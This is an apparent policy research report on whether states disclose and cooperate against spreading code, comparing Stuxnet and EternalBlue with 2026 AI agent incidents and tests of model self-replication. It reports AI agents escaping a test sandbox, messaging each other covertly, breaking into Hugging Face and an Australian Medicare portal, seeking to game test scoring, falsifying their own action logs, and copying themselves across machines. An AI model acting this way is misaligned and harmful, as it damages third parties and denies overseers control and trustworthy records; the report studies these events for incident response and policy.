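Kaspersky counted infections only on its own customers' computers, so its figures would understate infections in countries where it sold little software. Symantec monitored traffic to the worm's control servers, which is a better method but misses computers that are offline. This method also stopped working for Iran on 22 August, probably because Iran had blocked connections to those servers. Symantec's figures are therefore the better guide to where the worm was concentrated in July, while Kaspersky's show its later spread, with Kazakhstan and Russia ahead of Iran by September. Both counts include thousands of infected computers in countries that were not the target.

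### What rests on unnamed officials

The technical analysis is solid, and other evidence supports Natanz as the target. In November 2010, Iran's president acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain. It considered Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation.

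Turner (2010), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, told a US Senate committee on Symantec's behalf that nothing in Stuxnet's code definitively linked it to anyone. The main source for attributing the worm to the United States and Israel is *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), a New York Times article based on 18 months of interviews with American, European and Israeli officials, none of whom would be named. Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012) reports that the Washington Post published a similar account from officials within days. Neither government has openly admitted responsibility.

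Sanger's sources described a White House meeting in the summer of 2010, soon after the worm's "escape". Officials told President Obama that a programming error had let the worm spread from the plant to an engineer's computer, and from there to the internet. One of them blamed a change made by the Israelis and did not know whether Americans had been involved. Obama asked whether the code could do damage outside the plant, and they hedged. He also asked whether to shut the programme down, but decided to continue. Newer versions of the worm hit Natanz in the following weeks.

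Some of this is hard to reconcile with the technical record. Stuxnet spread through local networks and USB sticks, so an engineer's laptop would not have sent it around the world just by going online. Symantec also traced its samples to five organisations that it believed were close to the final target, which suggests that the worm was travelling towards Natanz as well as away from it. Sanger told WGBH (2012) that he and his colleagues had at first believed something like this, but then concluded that they "had it backward". The dates also conflict, because Sanger's sources placed the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges after the escape, at least several months later than the replacement of 1,000 machines that the Institute describes. The United States and Israel were still most likely responsible, but the details that participants remember from one meeting deserve less confidence.

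### A defender who did not know the source

The clean-up of Stuxnet went ahead without help from its makers. In July 2010, VeriSign revoked two stolen certificates that made parts of the worm look like legitimate software. On 2 August, Microsoft patched the flaw that let the worm spread from USB sticks. Symantec worked with national emergency teams to inform the owners of infected computers. The provider responsible for the worm's two control domains redirected them.

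The US Department of Homeland Security helped defend against Stuxnet. Its witness at the Senate hearing, McGurk (2010), said in *Statement for the Record* that the department had analysed the worm, briefed dozens of organisations and issued advisories on how to detect it. He said the department did not know which industrial process was the target. When asked who wrote Stuxnet, he replied that attribution was a job for other organisations, according to the notes of Peterson (2010), a specialist in industrial security. Peterson also complained that most of the useful information had come from Symantec and the German researcher Ralph Langner, not the department.

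If Sanger's account is right, one part of the American government was warning companies about a worm that another part had helped to make. McGurk may well not have known this. That possibility makes an American warning about an AI system harder for a foreign government to judge, because even an honest official may have been told very little.

A state that wrote the spreading code can explain what it does, which flaws it uses and how to remove it, while a victim state can share only what its analysts extract from the code. Symantec's team spent months studying Stuxnet, but five months after its discovery Turner told senators that the target was still unknown. Stuxnet's makers could have named the target immediately. They might also have been able to help with removal, although no public account suggests that they tried. The worm contained a routine for uninstalling itself and accepted new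 code from its control servers, much as Emotet later did.

The state that the code came from therefore has the most useful information and the strongest reasons to withhold it. Admitting its role invites blame, claims for damages and perhaps retaliation, whereas a victim who asks for help gets sympathy. Sanger reports that Obama worried that any acknowledgement would help other countries, terrorists or hackers justify their own attacks. Most of the computers Stuxnet infected were also in Iran, and a useful warning to Iran would have ended the operation.

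Stuxnet's makers also did not urgently need foreign help, because the worm did little harm to computers outside its target. But in 2011 the Department of Homeland Security was still warning that attackers could adapt the published code for use against other industrial equipment, The Register reported.

### EternalBlue: from secret tool to public worm

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows that Microsoft did not know about. The NSA used the tool for more than five years, according to *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. Former employees told the Post that some officials had discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft, but the agency kept using the tool.

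In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. Fortune (2016) reported that some officials suspected an insider like Edward Snowden and others a Russian break-in at the agency's headquarters, but that the investigators, led by the FBI, discounted both. At some point the NSA learned that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* summarises the Post's account that the agency then privately warned Microsoft, which issued a patch.

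| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| By about early 2012 | The NSA starts using EternalBlue | Unnamed former employees |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first NSA tools | Public |
| Before 14 March 2017, exact date unknown | The NSA warns Microsoft about the flaw | Washington Post report |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases a patch | Public |
| April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | Public |
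| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry begins to spread | Public |
| 14 May 2017 | Microsoft criticises governments for keeping flaws secret | Public |

WannaCry first appeared in Britain and Spain. It locked the files on each computer and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. Microsoft's *WannaCry ransomware attack* (2017) reports that it affected more than 300,000 computers at 100,000 businesses in over 150 countries.

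The private warning did some good, because computers that installed updates automatically had the patch 59 days before the attack. Without the warning, there might have been no patch at all. But the NSA did not tell the public how serious the flaw was, so until April the owners of Windows computers could not know that the update fixed a flaw that thieves could already exploit.

A public warning in March would have persuaded more of them to hurry. It would also have shown other criminals where to look, at a time when perhaps only the Shadow Brokers had the tool. That was a reasonable argument for silence in March, but not after April, when anyone could download EternalBlue. Even a prominent warning would have missed many people, as the slow uptake of the Conficker patch had shown.

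### The argument over keeping flaws secret

Two days after the outbreak, Microsoft said in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) that the attackers' methods had been stolen from the NSA. Brad Smith, its president, compared the theft to the American military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen", Fortune (2017) reported. He accused governments of stockpiling flaws they could not keep safe and, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Warns Governments Against Exploit Stockpiling*, repeated his call for a "Digital Geneva Convention". Microsoft was not neutral, since the flaw was in its own software, but its charge that the NSA had failed to protect a dangerous tool was accurate.

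Unnamed NSA officials defended EternalBlue as necessary for gathering foreign intelligence, according to SC Magazine. One former official called the amount of intelligence it produced "unreal". Once an agency reports a flaw, the software company fixes it and the agency loses that source of intelligence, while rival states go on using the flaws they have found themselves. If nobody else ever discovers the flaw, keeping it secret harms no one except the agency's targets.

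That last step assumes the agency can keep the tool to itself, and the NSA could not. International Business Times' *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* quotes a former NSA employee who had seen the danger and told the Post that the entire Defense Department would be vulnerable if a target discovered the exploit and used it against the United States. The Conversation points out that telling Microsoft five years earlier would have given users much more time to update. The strength of the case for secrecy therefore depends on how long the agency can expect to keep control of the tool, and the agency is badly placed to judge that.

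The American government has a procedure for weighing these interests, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) argues that the NSA seems to have applied the process to EternalBlue only when the agency could no longer prevent the flaw's release.

### What the two cases can show

Fixing the flaws that Stuxnet and EternalBlue exploited required Microsoft's help in both cases. The American government asked for that help with EternalBlue, but nobody has reported that Stuxnet's makers warned the company, which learned of the flaws from outside researchers. The value of secrecy had changed by 2017. In 2010, on Sanger's account, the operation against Natanz was still running and Stuxnet's makers still had a use for the worm. By early 2017 someone else had EternalBlue, and American government computers were exposed to it along with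 everyone else's.

This suggests that a state that needs help will disclose a secret when it is already lost or nearly so. That is mildly encouraging for a state facing a spreading AI system, because the system's activity abroad would make the event hard to hide for long. The timing is less encouraging, since the NSA had more than five years to tell Microsoft and reportedly did so only after the theft.

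EternalBlue is also a weak test of whether a government would ask foreigners for help. Microsoft, an American company, could send the patch to customers worldwide under its own name, so no foreign government had to learn where the warning came from. Selective disclosure was easy because a single domestic recipient could fix the flaw for everyone. A government trying to shut down copies of an AI system in foreign data centres would probably have no single domestic company that could do this for it.

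The evidence is also limited because both cases involve the same government, and the public knows what happened inside it mainly from anonymous officials, who may have wanted to make their own agency look careful. The known cases may also be unrepresentative, since a discreet warning to a foreign government that worked might never become public. The two cases do show that a state's code can reach computers in more than 150 countries without that state publicly admitting its role. They cannot show how often states stay silent, or what a state would do if its code were causing serious harm at home that only foreigners could stop.

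### How a commercial AI model differs from a secret weapon

Stuxnet's makers were hiding the whole operation, and warning Iran about the code would have defeated its purpose. A commercial AI model and its developer are publicly known, so a government that asked for help stopping one would be admitting an accident rather than a covert attack. The accident would also have no intended victim, so a frontier state and its rivals might both want the spreading system stopped.

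Silence would probably also delay identification for less time than it did with Stuxnet. Turner could find nothing in Stuxnet's code that identified its makers. Investigators who seized a copy of a commercial model could compare its behaviour or weights with those of known models, and might identify the developer within days.

Some reasons for secrecy would remain. To get a copy shut down, a government has to say where it is running, and a rival that learns this could take the weights instead of deleting them. Conficker's defenders had a milder version of this worry about their lists of infected machines. A developer may fear lawsuits and lost customers, and its government may want to protect an important industry. The developer would normally learn of the problem before its government did, and could be slow to report it, as some developers were in 2026.

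The comparison with Stuxnet is closer if the public has never heard of the model, such as a military system or one that a company uses only internally. A request for help would then reveal that the model exists and some of what it can do, which may be what the state most wants to hide.

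## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who was told, and when

In 2026, at least two AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, found that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by operating software, such as by running commands and visiting websites. The two best-documented cases involve OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. In June, one of its agents entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of this until September. In July, other OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

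In both cases, the agents sent commands to other companies' machines and planted small programs on them, but the models themselves ran at OpenAI, so neither case involved a spreading AI system. The cases are still the best available evidence of how soon a developer tells the people affected.

| Target | Unauthorized access | OpenAI learned of it | OpenAI told the target | First public statement | Who made it |
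|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September | Australian prime minister |
| New South Wales government | About a week before 6 October | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | Unclear |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test gave each agent a piece of vulnerable software to break into. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full ability.

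Some of the tasks were impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents given such tasks looked for ways to cheat. (Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.) The agents discovered they could leave messages for one another on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied them with software. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

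On 8 July, agents used a flaw in the same server to reach the internet. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed, and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of the worker systems that process Hugging Face's datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored.

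They controlled the captured systems much as a criminal controls a botnet. A program on each one checked a public page on Hugging Face's own website every five seconds for new commands and uploaded the results there, so the page served as a control server.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without outside help. Its staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and changed the stolen credentials. The company announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and reported it to the police. Staff could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but they didn't know which model it used. They had tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the hacking commands in the logs, so they used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on their own computers.

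On 17 July OpenAI, which did not yet suspect its own agents, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about unusual activity on its network led OpenAI's security staff to the ExploitGym agents. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to change them. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of them after the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary of OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference, Willison (2026) identifies this as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

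Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. Each company therefore had part of the evidence, and they made the connection only by comparing what they had. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack.

### What OpenAI had noticed earlier

OpenAI told Hugging Face promptly, within hours of finding the connection, but it could have stopped the tests before the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that OpenAI's own report describes several missed warnings.

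Around 26 May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test. They found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the Artifactory server crashed under the agents' activity, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and told its maker, JFrog, about the flaw the next day. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

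OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. Some employees had known since May that the company's agents were escaping their sandbox, but those with the authority to act apparently had not, so it is difficult to say when "OpenAI" knew. A government that depends on a developer for warning could receive it weeks late even if no one tried to hide anything.

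The outside investigation cannot show how well OpenAI responded, because OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also pointed out the narrow date range. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the outside report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also say they were aware while editing that their report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in.

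The dates on which OpenAI noticed each warning therefore come from OpenAI alone. They are probably accurate, since a company trying to protect its reputation would be unlikely to invent them, but there may be other warnings it has not found. The agents had researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All the alterations they saw were small, but a developer reconstructing an incident from such records could get parts of it wrong.

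### Who stopped the attack

OpenAI began shutting down the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, too late to stop the attack. This was about five and a half hours after the alert and six days after the agents' last known activity at Hugging Face, which had already removed them from its systems. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack had wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why so many ended at once.

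OpenAI could have ended the agents' part in the incident at any time by stopping its own runs, much as police could shut down a botnet's control server if it were in their own building. The program on Hugging Face's systems would have kept checking for commands, but no agent would have been there to send any.

Even so, a complete shutdown took surprisingly long. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the family of research models mainly responsible and locked away their weights. Six days later it found another version from the same family still running. If a developer needs ten days to find every running copy of a model on its own computers, finding every copy on someone else's would presumably be much harder.

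OpenAI also needed help from other companies. Hugging Face had to change its credentials, JFrog had to fix Artifactory, and OpenAI had to remove the agents' files from an account at a storage service it calls "Organization 1". OpenAI does not say where that service is based. These were ordinary dealings between companies, and none of the reports describes a request to a foreign government.

### The Medicare portal

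The Australian case was much less serious as an attack, but the delay was longer. OpenAI had given an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, the task of researching medical spending. The fullest account is Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament on 23 November. (Information Age is the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.)

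The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then found a way to give the Medicare statistics portal's server instructions without a password. It read parts of some internal program files, obtained a list of other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

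OpenAI found the breach, which nobody in Australia had noticed, while reviewing billions of its agents' past runs. It had started the review because of the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September at 2.42 am Australian time.

The email went to an inbox for public reports of security flaws. Staff at the agency first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it four days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time, from New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly.

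By Australian dates, the agent entered the portal on 19 June, and the announcement came 97 days later.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 54 |
| From that record to the email | 29 |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 |
| From there to the public announcement | 5 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 84 days for the first two stages, one more than this table, because it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.

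Albanese complained that there had been no notification until 10 September (quoted in Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). This was fair, but his own government took another two weeks to tell the public. The released messages show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. An affected government may also want some control over when the news comes out, and a frontier state would have to consider this before telling it anything.

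OpenAI had at least one chance to raise the matter at a much higher level. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in early September, about a week before the email, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news report copied on the aggregator site HeadTopics. It is not clear whether Altman knew about the breach at the time.

### OpenAI's explanations

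On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and gave two explanations. He said the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before contacting those affected (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

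The second explanation accounts for the choice of inbox but not for the 29-day delay. The first is more relevant to the delay and has some merit, since OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents and an early notice might have been wrong. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of an AI incident can take weeks or months. But it suggested that a narrower first investigation could provide the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

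In July, OpenAI published its first account of the Hugging Face attack one day after making the connection, labelled the findings preliminary, and corrected them later. The first version described one of the models as "pre-release", which suggested that customers might soon be using it. A week later OpenAI clarified that the model was a research prototype never intended for release, and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. The first version also said that the agents had been after the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they were mainly interested in the scoring. There is no sign that the first version's errors and omissions did much harm.

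The delay left an Australian government server open to anyone else who found the flaw. OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least a month before the government did, and it was still there when Services Australia checked the portal in September.

The more likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the attack. Its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might have identified the company themselves. In Australia, nobody was looking for a breach, and Kwon accepted at the hearing that it might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email.

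OpenAI also deserves credit for reporting a breach that it could probably have kept quiet. It told the inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* adds that the company's review goes back to November 2025, so more incidents may come to light. OpenAI seems to have been slow and badly organised, but the evidence does not suggest that it meant to conceal the breach permanently.

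Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected organisations immediately, even if it did not fully understand what had happened. In the week before the hearing, OpenAI had already alerted the New South Wales government to another breach within 48 hours. KBC attributes this speed to a new system that monitors models during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't.

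### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic's agents have also broken into other organisations' websites, according to Information Age. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts since the Hugging Face attack and found no breach of an Australian government website. No outside body has confirmed this, so the public has to rely on the company's search of its own records, as it does with OpenAI's chronology.

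### Whether needing help made a difference

OpenAI was quickest to contact the companies whose help it needed. Only JFrog could fix Artifactory for all its users, and OpenAI reported the first flaw to JFrog one day after finding that its own server had been compromised. It contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials within about a day of the alert on its own network, before it knew that it had caused the attack. It needed nothing from Services Australia and waited 29 days to contact the agency.

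This is weak evidence that a party discloses sooner when it cannot solve the problem alone, because each case has another explanation. Security researchers routinely report flaws to software makers, and Hugging Face's attack was already in the news. The Medicare breach was almost two months old when OpenAI found it, so there was no attack in progress to stop. The New South Wales case is evidence against the idea, since OpenAI apparently needed no help there either but gave notice within two days. By then it had better monitoring, and a senior executive was about to face questions from parliament.

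OpenAI also revealed very little in these requests. JFrog needed to know about a flaw in its product, and Hugging Face needed to know which credentials to change. OpenAI did not have to tell either company what its research model could do, so it avoided the problem that a state with a secret model would face.

The main gap in this evidence is that companies made the decisions. OpenAI, not the US government, notified the Australian government, which is on friendly terms with the United States. The notice is therefore little guide to whether an American administration would pass on such a warning, especially to a rival.

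### Australia's new reporting rules

On 10 November, Albanese announced that his government had accepted every recommendation of a review into the Medicare breach. Companies will have to report cyber incidents caused by AI systems and cases in which the systems do not behave as intended. A new regulator will be able to fine those that break the rules. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 that sets out the safety requirements. Disclosure is currently voluntary. *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a report by the Czech television channel ČT24 based on Reuters, says OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged this to parliament. Both companies said they would welcome compulsory reporting.

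The review also recommended a time limit, though the government has not yet said how long it will be. HeadTopics reports that companies that give timely notice can expect some protection from penalties. This is sensible, because a developer that fears punishment for an incident has a reason not to report it. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI model, which could discourage reporting if the protection does not cover it.

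A notification deadline that starts when the developer discovers the breach would have shortened the 29 days OpenAI waited before writing to Services Australia, but not the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach.

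## What stopping a spreading AI system would require from other countries

A developer could not stop a spreading AI system by ending its own runs, although OpenAI had that option during the attack on Hugging Face. Someone would have to shut down each copy where it was running, and many of the people able to do that would be subject to another country's laws. How much help a frontier state would need from other countries depends partly on how well AI systems can copy themselves. Researchers tested the full self-copying process in May 2026.

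### How well AI models can copy themselves

To copy itself onto someone else's computer, a model has to break in, transfer its weights and start running there. Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested all these steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). They believe they were the first to do so.

In each run, an agent on one simulated computer had to break into a second, which ran a small web application with a single security flaw. The prompt named the target but not the flaw. Once inside, the agent had to transfer a model's weights and start the model on the new machine without human help. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered questions.

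Four of the ten models were versions of Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so these models could copy themselves. Agents running on Claude and GPT models could not reach those models' weights, which are on the developers' servers, so they instead copied Qwen3.5-122B, which has 122 billion weights.

| Model | What it copied | Successful runs | Success rate, leaving out refusals | Success rate, all runs |
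|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
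| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The two rates differ because some models often refused the task. The lower rate shows what a model did when asked. Refusals offer little protection with a model like Qwen, since anyone who holds the weights can train it to stop refusing, so the higher rate is the better guide to what a model can do.

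Claude Opus 4.6's 81% result shows how well a frontier model could break in and install a different model. To copy itself, Claude would first have needed to get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems, which the experiment did not test.

The researchers also tested whether the copies could make further copies. In simulation, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs against a second target and 6% against a third. The researchers then rented real machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. It copied itself to the other three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, exploiting a different flaw each time, and the researchers then stopped it. One demonstration can't establish a success rate, but shutting down all four copies would have involved four countries.

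An AI system that copies itself spreads only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone switches it off. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p* and a copy has time for *n* attempts, that average is *np*. A copy needs about three attempts to replace itself at a success rate of 33%, and about 17 at 6%. Air and colleagues report that a replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts take about as long, a copy would have to survive for roughly 1.5 to 17 hours. They also cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder.

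On those figures, a system could copy itself fast enough to spread, but a shortage of suitable targets might hold it back. The test applications were easy to break into and had none of the defences a company would normally add. They also stored login details where real websites rarely keep them. The agents knew the address of each target, and every target had the right chips. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable machines with such chips on the open internet is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test it.

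### Earlier tests, and whether models try

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured the separate skills that self-replication requires since 2025. Its *RepliBench* consists of 86 tasks in 20 groups, covering obtaining resources, getting model weights out of a developer's systems, running them elsewhere and keeping them running there. The first five models it tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded at many of the parts. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. According to Air and colleagues, the institute's measure of this capability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These figures are not directly comparable with the Palisade rates, because succeeding at parts of a task is easier than completing the whole.

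The institute saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues, however, describe an experiment in which more than half the models tested tried to copy themselves when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to a group of machines. This result makes an accident conceivable, but researchers designed the situation that produced it.

METR described "rogue replication" as a distinct threat in 2024, before any model could carry out the whole process. As models got better at this, Anthropic and OpenAI gave it less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy at first listed autonomous replication as a reason to impose stricter safeguards, but the company weakened that provision in 2024 and removed the ability from the list in 2026. OpenAI moved the same ability to a category that does not hold up a model's release.

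Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who agrees that the ability is now real, but it also reports that experts think it is too soon to panic. It cites another group of researchers who argue that a system's objectives, persistence and access to tools matter far more than whether it can start another copy. This is a fair objection to alarm about the Palisade result but a weaker one to planning, since a government needs to know whom it would call before a more capable system appears.

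### The two tasks part by part

The table compares what defenders did in the botnet cases with what they would face in an AI system that carried its own weights.

| Part of a botnet | Who acted on it | AI counterpart | Who controls that | Whether the method carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names | Registries and registrars | Domain names and cloud accounts that the copies use | Registries and cloud companies | Partly, because a copy can run without a domain name |
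| Control servers | Police and hosting firms | The developer's own servers, if the model still runs there | The developer | Yes in that case, otherwise there may be nothing to seize |
| Peer-to-peer links | Police and companies in Sality's case, nobody in Conficker's | Connections between copies | Internet providers and data centres | Poorly, because cutting the links leaves the copies running |
| Infected machines | Owners, internet providers and sometimes police | Rented or hacked computers with AI chips | Cloud companies, data centres and other owners | Partly, because the machines may be easier to find but have no dependable delete command |
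| Backups | Police, when they found them | Stored weights | Storage services and anyone with a copy | Poorly, and hardly at all if the weights are public |
| Human operators | Police and courts | A person who released the system, if there is one, and the accounts that pay for its computers | Police, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges | For the money, but arrests require a person |

Defenders got most of their results from the first two rows, where a few organisations could disable machines they had never seen. In the AI case, the machines' owners would have to do much more of the work, and they were the hardest people to reach in every botnet case.

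### Fewer machines to search

The AI system's hardware requirements would help defenders most. Conficker could run on almost any unpatched Windows computer, but Qwen3.5-122B needs two high-end data centre chips and about 119 gigabytes of space for its weights. Air and colleagues say that only a small fraction of the servers reachable from the internet have suitable chips. The owners of those servers are mostly businesses, which can notice unusual activity and switch a machine off, whereas many people who never removed Conficker did not know they had it.

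This advantage is shrinking. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself more often than a model more than four times its size, using a single older chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Air and colleagues cite an estimate that models this small fit on the best home graphics cards. If such models become good enough to find their own targets, defenders will again have to ask home users to clean their computers. The largest frontier models would still need specialised equipment, though Air and colleagues warn that a smaller model might be enough for a capable system.

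Smaller companies also control some of the chips. Three smaller cloud providers supplied the four machines in the demonstration. One of them, Spheron, supplied both the American and the Finnish machine, so it could have switched off copies in two countries without a request between governments. A frontier state might be able to stop many copies this way if its own companies run data centres abroad, much as Microsoft could protect customers worldwide from EternalBlue. But this approach would not have reached the Indian machine, which came from another provider. A country may also object when a foreign government orders a company to shut down computers on its territory.

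A system with access to funds could also rent computers instead of hacking them all. At $1 to $2 an hour, $1,000 pays for one machine for three to six weeks. Large cloud companies check new customers mainly to make sure they can pay. Stricter checks and frozen accounts would make spreading harder, but banks and cryptocurrency exchanges in still more countries would have to cooperate.

### No controller to cut off

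Most of the successful copies in the Palisade tests had their own weights and software, so they did not depend on the machine they came from. Redirecting a domain name would not stop such a copy, though it might prevent it from finding others. In some runs, agents instead downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, which could have interrupted the transfers. But a frontier model's weights are normally secret, so Hugging Face would have no public download to block.

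Partial cooperation between countries would achieve more against an AI system with no controller than it did against the Conficker worm. If defenders missed a few of Conficker's domain names, its author could gain access to most of the infected machines within a day. A missed copy of such an AI system does not immediately bring back the copies that defenders have shut down.

Removing most of the system's copies might set it back only briefly, however. If the number of copies doubled every day, a system that lost 99% of them would recover in less than a week, because seven doublings multiply a population by 128. Countries would therefore have to act at about the same time, as they did against Avalanche, and close the security flaws that the system was using. The organisers of the Avalanche takedown needed more than a year to prepare for it.

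Cleaning would be harder as well. Police removed Emotet through its own update mechanism, and PlugX had a delete command. An AI model has no equivalent that defenders can rely on. Researchers have shown that text placed where an agent will read it can take over the agent's behaviour, so defenders might be able to plant instructions that make a copy stop. But finding text that works usually takes many attempts, and a defender may have only brief contact with the system. The developer would be best placed to find it, because it could practise on its own copy of the weights.

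### No operator to arrest, and less time

Air and colleagues expect criminals and states to have reasons to release self-replicating agents deliberately. After a deliberate release, police would have someone to arrest, but the arrest would not stop the copies. If the spread began by accident, there might be nobody to arrest.

Some botnets have kept running without active operators. PlugX went on infecting USB drives after its makers abandoned it, and Conficker survived for years without orders. Neither changed during that time, so defenders could return to the problem whenever they had the staff and money. An AI system, however, could try a different method when one stopped working, without being told to.

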